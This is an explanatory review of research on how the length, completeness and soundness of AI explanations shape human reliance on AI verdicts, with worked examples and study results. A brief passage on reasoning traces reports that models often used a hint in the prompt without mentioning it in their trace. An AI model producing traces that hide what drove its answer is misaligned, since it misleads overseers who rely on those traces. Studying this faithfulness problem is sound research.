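# How the Length and Completeness of AI Explanations Affect Reliance on AI Verdicts

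## What an AI explanation is and what it means to rely on one

An AI explanation is the material an AI system presents with an output to account for it. A fact-checking tool may label a claim false and add a paragraph about the evidence. A chatbot may answer an exam question with option B and add the steps that lead to it. The answer, label or recommendation is the verdict, and the text supporting it is the rationale. Most research on such texts belongs to explainable AI, a field between computer science and psychology. *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023) distinguishes interpretability, which lets a person observe a system's inner workings, from explainability, which accounts for a result after the system has computed it.

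People read an AI's rationale to decide whether to accept its verdict, which they often cannot check in any other way. Designers have to choose how much text to show them.

### One verdict, several rationales

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) includes a physics question about a moving 1.5 kg cart that hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022, had to choose which quantity the two carts have in common immediately afterwards: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum. It correctly chose velocity. The researchers then had the model write several rationales for that same answer. The most basic was a statement that the model was sure. A one-sentence version added a reason, that velocity "is a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions". A third version was about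 135 words long.

A reader given only the bare statement can only decide how far to trust the model. The one-sentence version adds a reason that can be checked, and that reason is false even though the answer is right. Collisions conserve momentum, not velocity, so if the heavy cart arrives at 4 metres per second, the joined pair moves off at 3. A reader who remembers some mechanics can notice the error, but to anyone else the explanation just sounds like physics.

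The long version is more useful because it addresses the competing options. The carts stick together, so they move at the same velocity, and since their masses differ, their kinetic energies and momenta must differ too. A reader can follow this reasoning and confirm the answer without trusting anyone. But the extra text also gives the reader another error to find, because it attributes the shared velocity to conservation of momentum. Carts that bounce apart also conserve their total momentum, but they leave at different velocities.

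### Kinds of explanation

Studies of reliance use the word "explanation" for several kinds of text. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) defines extractive rationales, or extracted snippets, as a subset of the input words. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) adds that the highlighted passage should be enough to make the prediction without the rest of the document. Free-text rationales are new prose, which can supply background knowledge or a step of reasoning that the input never states.

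*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which an AI system assessed the claim that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy that went into building it. The system judged the claim false. An extractive rationale for that verdict could be a single phrase from the evidence, "a good wind site could generate it in three years or less". The free-text rationale in the experiment made three numbered points: the claim came from a misrepresented quotation, well-placed windmills repay their energy cost quickly, and a second document reported that turbines produce more energy than their manufacture consumes. A reader can check that the extracted phrase is in the source, but has to work out why it refutes the claim. The free-text rationale explains why, and the reader then has to judge whether the explanation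 is sound.

A reasoning trace, which researchers also call a chain of thought, is the text that a model generates before its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes "internal reasoning tokens" (tokens are the units of text a model processes) that help a model plan and inspect alternatives before it responds. A reasoning summary is a shortened account of the trace that the user sees instead. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* quotes documentation that offers "concise" and "detailed" summaries. OpenAI has a separate setting for reasoning effort, with values from none to max depending on the model. Because the two settings are independent, the length of a summary is a poor guide to how much reasoning preceded the answer.

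Any of these texts can convince a reader without accurately describing the model's computation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. In the cart example, Steyvers and colleagues first obtained the model's answer, velocity, then put it into a second prompt that told GPT-3.5 to explain why it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The model produced fluent text for each instruction, but the texts cannot all describe how it arrived at velocity, since one of the "not sure" versions ended by naming linear momentum as the correct answer.

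Reasoning traces are more likely than explanations written afterward to show how a model reached its answer, since they come before the answer and can influence it. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models frequently based an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in the trace. It also cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the task. One test is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats the trace as weak evidence about the underlying computation. The same guide notes that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

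### Length, completeness, soundness and three kinds of accuracy

Length is how much text the reader sees, measured in words, characters or share of the input. Completeness is how much the explanation includes of what is relevant to the verdict. An omission is a premise or step that the verdict depends on but the explanation leaves out. Soundness is how accurately the explanation describes the way the system works.

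*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows the terms soundness and completeness from formal logic and summarizes them as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth". The researchers varied both in explanations of a music recommender, which selected songs by combining 100 decision trees, each a sequence of tests on song features such as tempo. To lower soundness, they explained the choice with a much simpler model, a single tree that tested one feature. To lower completeness, they showed only five of the fifteen listeners whose tastes had shaped the recommendation and left out other information, such as the system's certainty. Completeness in this study refers to the system, but a reader judging a verdict on a claim or an exam question usually needs the facts and steps that bear on whether the verdict is right, including any that count against it.

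Longer explanations are often more complete, but not always. GPT-3.5's default rationale for the cart question is about 120 words, close to the length of the long version described above. It repeats the point that the carts share a velocity, making it three times in all, and omits kinetic energy. The long version covers both kinetic energy and momentum in one sentence. Experiments differ in how well they separate length from completeness. Warren and colleagues edited their rationales so that the different types for each claim were equivalent in length. Steyvers and colleagues got their short rationales by telling the model to use as few words as possible, which removes reasons as well as words. If readers respond differently to the short text, either change could be the cause.

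Soundness is also separate from truth about the world. If GPT-3.5 really chose velocity because it treated velocity as a conserved quantity, the one-sentence rationale would be a sound description of the model but a false statement about physics.

The word "accuracy" causes similar trouble, because researchers apply it to three different things:

- Verdict accuracy is whether the AI system's answer is correct.
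- Explanation accuracy is whether the statements in the explanation are true.
- Decision accuracy is whether the reader's own final answer is correct.

In the cart example, the verdict is correct but the short explanation is inaccurate. A reader who accepts the verdict makes an accurate decision, though for a bad reason or no reason. A more careful reader who notices the false physics and therefore rejects the verdict makes the wrong decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that Morrison and colleagues extended the standard measures to cover cases where a correct prediction comes with an incorrect explanation, or the reverse. When study participants rate an explanation's accuracy, they report an impression that may not match the accuracy of the verdict, the explanation or the decision.

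### Relying on a verdict

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. A person may follow a system they distrust because they have nothing better, or ignore the advice of a system they praise. *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* measured both in an experiment with 380 people and found that explanations increased reliance in some pricing decisions but did not change reported trust. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

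Reliance is appropriate when a reader accepts correct verdicts and rejects incorrect ones. That leaves two ways to go wrong.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict is correct** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Verdict is incorrect** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The meaning of rejecting an AI verdict depends on the task. On a true-or-false claim, a reader who rejects "false" has chosen "true". On a question with four options, a reader who rejects the AI's answer has three left and may pick another wrong one. Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues chose between using the AI prediction and doing more research, so rejecting the prediction left the question unanswered.

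The table also doesn't show what the reader would have answered alone. Someone who already held the same answer agrees with the AI system without relying on it. Raees and Papangelis describe a refinement by Schemmer and colleagues, which records the reader's answer before and after the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often readers switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often readers kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Neither measure includes cases where the reader's first answer and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong.

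Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review collect a first answer in this way. But making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's output is also a known remedy for over-reliance, called cognitive forcing, and the review lists it among the interventions that helped. Participants in these experiments may therefore read an explanation more carefully than people would in ordinary use.

### Calibration and discrimination

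Some studies ask readers how likely a verdict is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Two properties of those estimates matter. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE:

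$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*N* is the number of confidence estimates. The analyst divides the confidence scale into *M* bins of equal width, and *B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of estimates in bin *m*, with |*B<sub>m</sub>*| as its size. In that bin, conf(*B<sub>m</sub>*) is the average confidence and acc(*B<sub>m</sub>*) is the share of verdicts that are correct. The formula averages the absolute gap between the two across all bins, giving more weight to bins with more estimates. A score of zero is perfect, but a high score may come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture, because absolute gaps don't show direction.

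For discrimination they use the AUC, short for area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{R\,W}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{W} I\,[\,r_i>w_j\,]$$

*R* is the number of right verdicts and *W* the number of wrong ones. *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reader's confidence in right verdict *i*, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is their confidence in wrong verdict *j*. The indicator *I* equals 1 when *r<sub>i</sub>* is higher than *w<sub>j</sub>* and 0 otherwise. The AUC is therefore the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong verdict in which the reader had more confidence in the right one. A value of 1 means the reader had more confidence in the right verdict in every pair, and 0.5 is the value expected by chance. The formula as written counts ties as 0, but the examples below follow the usual convention of counting each tie as half.

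A reader can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose 70 of 100 verdicts are correct. A reader who gives every verdict 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but has an AUC of 0.5 because the ratings don't help find the 30 errors. A second reader who gives every correct verdict 100% and every incorrect one 80% has an AUC of 1 but an ECE of 0.24, because their confidence is 80 points too high on 30% of the verdicts.

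### Better totals, fewer caught errors

An explanation can improve decisions overall and still make readers worse at catching mistakes, as the same 100 verdicts show. The figures are invented for illustration. The task is true-or-false, so rejecting a wrong verdict gives the right answer.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted (of 70) | 49 | 63 |
| Incorrect verdicts accepted (of 30) | 15 | 24 |
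| Incorrect verdicts rejected (of 30) | 15 (50%) | 6 (20%) |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 64 | 69 |

With the explanation, the reader accepts 14 more correct verdicts and 9 more incorrect ones, a net gain of 5 right decisions. Decision accuracy alone doesn't show that over-reliance has grown from 15 cases to 24, or that the reader has become worse at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones. If acceptance counts as full confidence and rejection as none, the AUC drops from 0.60 to 0.55. A reader who accepted every verdict would make 70 right decisions, one more than the reader with the explanation.

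The gain also depends on how accurate the AI system is. The explanation raises acceptance of correct verdicts by 20 percentage points and of incorrect ones by 30. If the acceptance rates stay fixed and only 60 of the 100 verdicts are correct, the reader makes 62 right decisions with or without the explanation. If only 50 are correct, the explanation reduces right decisions from 60 to 55. The total also treats all errors as equally harmful. Where accepting an incorrect verdict does more damage than rejecting a correct one, as it may in medicine, 69 right decisions could be a worse result than 64.

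*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder pattern of this kind from a real experiment. Natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it split the advice by type of input. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so the experiment provides no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Overall appropriate reliance can rise without such an improvement, because an equal rise in acceptance of both kinds of advice increases it whenever more than half of the advice is correct.

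## What a reader can work out from a short rationale

An explanation can help readers tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones only if it gives them something to reason with. A short rationale leaves readers to fill in the reasoning it omits. People do this easily in conversation, where a few words often explain a good deal, and the argument for short AI rationales starts from that observation.

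### Brevity in everyday explanation

The philosopher H. P. Grice argues in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that conversation is a cooperative activity in which speakers normally follow certain maxims that serve its purpose. Two of them concern quantity. A speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires, and should not give more. Similarly, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, "rather than two or six". Grice is less sure of the second maxim because saying too much might only waste time, although it can also raise side issues or make hearers think the extra information has some particular point.

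Experiments suggest that padding can weaken a good reason when readers assume that someone chose every detail for a purpose. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research on how people explain things to each other, describes a study by Tetlock and Boettger in which participants predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme, raising the grades expected from 3 hours of study and lowering those expected from 31. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared among participants who were told that a random process had picked the facts.

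Miller also argues that people rarely want a complete account of why something happened. He cites a story about a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, whose causal chain contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. Someone explaining the accident would mention one or two, usually chosen by contrasting what happened with what might have happened instead. For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere. The seals are the better explanation because oxygen was also present at the launches that didn't end in an explosion.

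How much a speaker can leave out depends on what the listener already knows. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) give an example in which Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned and she answers that she was just in Rome. Bob can infer that Rome was sunny and that Alice spent time outdoors. If he knows that it rained there all week, or already knew about the trip, the answer leaves him puzzled. Speakers adjust for this. In another experiment that Miller reviews, people read a police report about a school fight and then explained the fight differently depending on what they believed their listener already knew. A tool that shows every user the same one-line rationale doesn't adjust for what each user knows.

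The case for brevity is also weaker for verdicts than for most everyday explanations. Bob can see the tan and only wants to know where it came from, but someone reading a fact-check doesn't yet know whether the claim is false. Miller gives the example "The water is hot because the central heating is on". This is an explanation to a listener who has felt the water, but an argument to one who doubts that the water is hot, and it works as an argument only if the listener accepts that the heating is on and that the heating warms the water. A rationale for an uncertain verdict is also an argument, so the reader may need a premise that would be tedious in an explanation.

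People's preference for simple explanations is also a poor guide to whether those explanations are true. In experiments described in the same review, Lombrozo told people about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. Many chose the single disease even when the combination was more probable given the information they had. The preference weakened when she stated the probability of the combination outright.

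### The shortest text that suffices for a model

Computer scientists built brevity into the definition of an extractive rationale. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two neural networks together on online beer reviews. A generator selects words from a review, and an encoder predicts the reviewer's ratings from those words alone. In one review with five stars for appearance, the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

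Nobody tells the generator which words are the right ones. It learns to select them because training minimizes the average of this cost:

$$\mathrm{cost}=\lVert \mathrm{enc}(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert+\lambda_2\sum_t |z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

Here **x** is the review, **y** is the set of true ratings, and **z** is a string of ones and zeros that marks each word as selected or not. The first term is the prediction loss, the squared difference between the true ratings and those the encoder predicts from the selected words. The second term counts the selected words. The third counts the switches between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. The beer phrase has six words and two switches, one at each end, while six isolated words from the middle of the review would have twelve switches. The two λ values set the penalty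 for each word and each switch. Roughly speaking, a word stays in the rationale only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds in penalties.

This formula has no term for a human reader. Lei and colleagues "will assume that a short selection is interpretable" and then optimize for prediction. They tested whether the selected words fell inside sentences that people had labelled as about the right aspect of the beer. For appearance, 96% of the selected words did, with 14% of the text selected. This shows that the words were on topic, but a person could still be unable to tell what rating an on-topic phrase supports.

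A snippet that is enough for the encoder may not be enough for a person, because they interpret it with different knowledge. The encoder has learned from a great many reviews which words tend to accompany which ratings, and it was trained to interpret the kind of snippet that the generator selects. If reviewers who mentioned a certain glass usually gave high marks, the name of the glass could be enough for an accurate prediction. A person who didn't know those statistics would see only the name of a glass. People also know how words such as "not" and "although" change the meaning of a sentence, and they expect a quotation to preserve that meaning.

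Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, give an example of a short rationale that misleads. A model that used 20% of the text of a film review correctly classified the review as positive, relying on the word "life-affirming", but the word "not" comes before it in the review. Someone who saw only the snippet would agree with the verdict for a reason the reviewer had denied. The verdict is correct and the quoted word is in the review, so checking either fact would not expose the problem. Nothing in the snippet shows that a negation is missing, and readers often fail to notice such gaps.

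Short rationales can also make the verdicts less accurate. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier system by Paranjape and colleagues that classified film reviews with 84.0% accuracy when it used less than half of the text, compared with 91.0% when it used all of it. Designers accepted that loss because they expected people to find the shorter explanations easier.

Sufficiency remains a standard criterion, and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) lists it among the properties that a sensible rationale should have. But *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) found that even highly informative rationales from people were unlikely to help a model classify the text correctly. It also found that the sufficiency score partly reflects how the rest of the text affects the model, because that text can interfere with the rationale.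 The score is therefore weak evidence of how much a human reader could learn from the rationale.

### Guessing a film review's verdict from part of its text

To test the assumption that shorter rationales are better, Shen and colleagues built a model called LimitedInk, which can extract a rationale of any chosen length. Like the beer system, it has one part that selects words and another that makes a prediction from them. It fixes the number of words in advance instead of only penalising each word selected. It also considers the surrounding text when ranking words, and favours continuous phrases. The researchers trained five versions, which used 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text. On film reviews, the best version used half of each review and scored 0.90 on F1, a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1. A comparable model that used the whole review scored only slightly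 higher, at 0.91.

The human test used 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly. For each review, the researchers prepared five LimitedInk rationales, one at each length, and five random selections of words at the same lengths. The random selections also favoured continuous stretches of text. Participants saw the selected words with everything else replaced by ellipses of random length, which hid the review's length. They guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

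The 110 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Together they completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each. The researchers divided them into groups so that nobody saw the same review twice, because someone who saw several versions could have pieced the text together.

When participants saw 10% of the text, their accuracy was 0.61 with LimitedInk's words and 0.63 with random words. The paper reports a statistically significant difference here (p = 0.02), but that test compares the average label participants chose, not how often they were right. With roughly 580 judgements for each combination of length and method, a gap of two percentage points could easily arise by chance. The result supports the conclusion that the shortest rationales were no better than random words, but not that they were worse.

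Longer rationales did help, most clearly with negative reviews. The table gives the share of negative reviews that participants correctly identified as negative.

| Share of the review shown | LimitedInk's words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 57% |
| 20% | 61% | 60% |
| 30% | 76% | 61% |
| 40% | 76% | 63% |
| 50% | 78% | 63% |

The random words help separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its content. When shown half of a review, participants recognized 15 percentage points more of the negative reviews if LimitedInk had chosen the words than if the words were random. Increasing the random text from 10% to 50% of the review raised recognition by only 6 points. The choice of words made less difference for positive reviews, and at 50% participants recognized 84% of them with either method.

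Shen and colleagues observed that the gains from longer rationales flattened, and suggested that readers have most of the information they need at around 40% of the text. Earlier systems typically extracted 10% to 30% from the same collection of reviews. The 40% figure is an interpretation of a curve with five points, and it shouldn't serve as a target for other kinds of text. No participant saw more than half of a review, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done with a whole one.

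All of the reviews came from one dataset, and all of the rationales from one model. The researchers also included only reviews that the model had classified correctly, which is a more serious limitation for the question of reliance. Participants never saw a rationale for a wrong verdict, so the study cannot show whether a short or a long one would have helped them catch an error. They didn't see the model's verdicts either. The experiment measured how well people could recover the model's label from the words it had used, and doing this well on a misclassified review could lead them to the wrong answer.

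*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) examined explanations that language models write themselves. Participants guessed how a model would answer a follow-up question, read its explanation of an earlier answer, and could then revise their guess. They also wrote down their reasons. The explanation helped when it stated a criterion that the model also used in the follow-up, because participants could pick out the key phrase and reason from it. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not addressed, they had no rule to apply and remained uncertain. These observations come from a qualitative reading of selected cases, so they don't show how large the effect is, but they suggest that one sentence can be enough if it contains the rule behind the answer.

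The effect of length is hard to isolate in such comparisons because different kinds of explanation naturally differ in length. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares how well several kinds help predict a model's behaviour. For one of its models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, explanations average 10 words with a template that presents individual words, 45 with a hybrid template, 26 when the model writes them after answering, and 31 when it reasons step by step before answering. Any difference in usefulness could come from their form as much as from their length.

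### Explaining more of a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues tested what people could learn about the system, rather than about a document as in the film-review experiment. They gave 17 people without a computer science background explanations of the music recommender described earlier. Each participant heard up to eight recommended songs, and after each one a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it.

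The four groups of participants received explanations that differed in soundness and completeness. All four also received a full list of the song features the system could use.

| Group | Account of how the system chose songs | Similar listeners shown | System's certainty | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | The actual model of 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
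| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One simplified tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | The actual model of 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | One tree with a single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The researchers scored each person's mental model, or understanding of how the system worked. They counted the correct statements each person made during the session and on a final questionnaire, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. For example, it was correct to say that the system found artists through similar listeners, and incorrect to name a feature that the system didn't use.

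Three of the four highest scores came from the group with high soundness and high completeness. The researchers had expected the medium group to do best because they thought its explanations balanced detail and simplicity, but most of its members scored low. People whose explanations were complete but unsound had the second-highest average, while those whose explanations were sound but incomplete were among the worst, which suggests that completeness mattered more than soundness.

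More complete explanations seem to have helped because they covered parts of the process that people would otherwise have had to guess. Participants in the two high-completeness groups mentioned an average of 5.5 features that the system used, compared with 4.3 in the other groups, and wrongly named 4.6 that it didn't use, compared with 6.3. Participants rarely consulted the overview, a flow chart of the whole process, but half of those who did went on to describe the process correctly. That was a higher proportion than for any other part of the explanation. Some additions had no measurable effect. For example, only two people mentioned the system's certainty, once each.

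Soundness on its own took up more of people's attention. The accurate account of the 100 trees was complicated, and people who received it kept returning to it, sometimes flipping back through the sheets for earlier songs. They looked at the flow chart or its equivalent less often than people with the simplest account did (0.8 times each, against 1.4). They also expressed more than twice as many uncertainties and requests for detail.

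The group whose explanations were complete but unsound, because they oversimplified the model, gave the three lowest trust ratings. One member could not understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness and never energy "or like, anything else". This suspicion was reasonable, since the real model used many features. Yet the same group thought the explanations were well worth the effort of reading. Their average score for benefits minus effort was more than three times that of the medium group or the group with sound but incomplete explanations.

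Although the list of inputs was complete, every participant at some point assumed that the system used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One read the list several times and still asked whether the computer considered the lyrics. So a reader of a short rationale may not know whether an unmentioned factor played no part or was left out.

With four or five people in each group, these differences are suggestive at best, and Kulesza and colleagues present the study as qualitative. They also increased completeness by adding different kinds of information at once, so the benefit could come mainly from the flow chart rather than from completeness in general. The scores measure how well people understood the recommender, and someone could understand it perfectly but be no better at judging whether a particular recommendation was good.

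### What additional rules cost the reader

Miller reports that Kulesza and colleagues later reduced their advice to three principles: be sound, be complete and don't overwhelm. The last conflicts with the other two. Two larger experiments measured the burden that explanations place on readers.

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people for experiments in which a fictional AI system recommended meals or medicines to aliens and explained each recommendation with a list of rules. For example, one rule might be that if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, the alien wants dairy or vegetables. Participants checked whether the recommendation was consistent with the rules and the facts about that alien. Because the recommendations were for aliens, participants had no prior knowledge to rely on. In the experiments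 on explanation size, the list had 2, 6 or 10 lines.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the design to 900 recruits and lists of 2, 5 or 10 lines. Besides checking recommendations, participants predicted what the system would recommend and worked out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. Both teams excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 59 to 88 participants in each experiment on size.

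| | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Added time per extra line | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| Added time per extra defined concept | 4.6 to 8.4 seconds | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |

At these rates, moving from two lines to ten adds about half a minute to each answer in the earlier study and eight or nine seconds in the later one. People also liked the longer lists less. In the earlier study, the eight extra lines lowered ratings by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale.

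Like extra lines, new terms that were defined in one rule and used in later ones made the lists harder to use. One list, for example, defined "windy" to mean that the alien was checking the news or coughing. Such a definition can shorten the rules that follow, and the researchers expected it to save time, but participants were 8 to 15 seconds slower than when the rule spelled out the full condition. A writer who shortens a rationale by introducing a technical term may therefore make it slower to use.

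These results are compatible with the music study because the flow chart there gave participants information they lacked about the recommender. In the size experiments, even a two-line list contained what a participant needed to answer. Many of the extra lines were rules that didn't apply to the alien in question, and participants had to read them to rule them out. This is close to Grice's example of the six screws, where the extra screws are genuine but someone has to sort through them to find the ones that fit.

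The effect of the extra lines on accuracy is less clear. Narayanan and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the decline was statistically significant in the medicine version, but they considered the effects on accuracy much weaker than those on time. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of list length on accuracy. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people may have avoided errors by taking longer, which a hurried reader might not do. The ratings may also be skewed, because paid workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner and may dislike long lists for that reason alone. Both teams cite a more realistic task in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict a model's estimates of house prices. Longer explanations made those predictions less accurate.

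## Why missing steps go unnoticed

An explanation can mislead by stating something false or by leaving out something the verdict depends on. Readers can check a false statement because it is on the page, but to find an omission they have to work out what the explanation should have included, and they may lack the knowledge to do so.

Suppose an AI system answers the question about the colliding carts by explaining that they move off at the same velocity, so their momenta must differ. This follows only if the carts have different masses. They do, and a reader who remembers the question may fill in the missing step without noticing. But the explanation would read just as smoothly if both carts had a mass of 1 kg, even though their momenta would then be equal and the conclusion wrong.

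### What makes an explanation seem complete

Every explanation leaves something out, since a reader can always ask what caused the first cause, but people still find some explanations more complete than others. In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani propose that readers build mental models of explanations, which are small simulations of what happened. An explanation should seem complete when it forms one connected model, and less complete when the reader has to keep several in mind. For example, if being outside made someone breathe in pollen and the pollen made them sneeze, the reader can join the two statements into one sequence. If being outside caused the sneezing and a cold also caused it, the reader needs a separate model for each cause.

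The researchers tested this with invented subjects, such as a factory device called a Zindo, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants imagined they were teachers and rated students' explanations from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete).

| Form of the explanation | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
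| A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| A causes C | 2.71 | Not included |

Connected chains scored highest in both experiments, by about half a point. The single statement "A causes C" was a problem for the theory because it forms one model with no gap, but people rated it no more complete than the explanations that need two models. Korman and Khemlani connect this with an earlier experiment by Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird on why a package never arrived. People thought it more probable that the package "went astray because it had the wrong address" than that it went astray, although the longer statement can't be more probable than the shorter one it contains.

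Participants could not know whether anything they read about the Zindo was true, so their ratings reflect how well the statements connect. A false chain of statements could therefore seem as complete as a true one.

Korman and Khemlani later applied the theory to gaps in explanations. According to the abstract in *New theory on explanatory completeness*, an unspecified causal link anywhere in an explanation makes the reader keep track of several models, and people in four experiments preferred explanations that needed only one. *Explanatory Completeness*, an abstract about three other experiments, reports that people could detect breaks in a causal chain when asked to choose questions about its links.

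Readers who do notice a gap think less of the explanation. Korman and Khemlani cite a study by Zemla and colleagues in which everyday explanations that people found more incomplete also received lower quality ratings (a correlation of −0.65).

People can also discover gaps by trying to write an explanation themselves. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, asked 51 students how well they understood devices such as zippers and can openers, then had them explain in writing how each one works. Average ratings of understanding fell from 4.23 to 3.54 on a seven-point scale. Ratings fell further when students thought their explanation had left out more, but students' judgments of its accuracy did not predict the drop. Someone who only reads an explanation never has to produce the missing step. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher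 (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, argue that people rarely consider what information they might be missing, and so assume they have enough.

### Planting errors in moral reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often readers notice a missing step compared with other errors in *Critical or Compliant?*. They took 400 moral scenarios from a collection in which annotators had labelled the behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. Each scenario had an image and a short description. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, wrote step-by-step reasoning that led to a verdict. Each scenario appeared once with the annotators' verdict and once with the opposite verdict, for 800 combinations.

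The researchers left some of these chains of reasoning clean and planted one error in each of the others:

- For an omission, they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed the transition between its neighbours.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence to deny its main claim, so that it conflicted with an earlier step.
- For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the description supported.

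Two annotators checked a sample of 120 edited chains and found the intended error in 95.8% of them.

The 800 participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, and each saw one chain. They first said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The table gives the results and a sensitivity score, *d′*, calculated here from the published rates.

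| Chain | Readers who reported an error | *d′* | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.4 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers missed six in ten omissions, but only about three in ten contradictions and hallucinations. Park and colleagues suggest that some of the missing steps seemed too obvious to mention, so readers accepted the argument without asking whether the unstated premise was justified. The question about factual or logical errors may also have contributed, because a missing step is arguably neither, and a reader who noticed one could reasonably have answered no.

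### Allowing for false alarms

Some readers report errors in anything, as the 15.5% for clean chains shows. The score *d′* (pronounced "d prime") takes this into account. It comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to notice something from the willingness to report it:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of flawed chains in which readers reported an error, and *F* is the share of clean chains in which they did. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For omissions, *z*(0.394) is −0.27 and *z*(0.155) is −1.02, so *d′* is 0.75.

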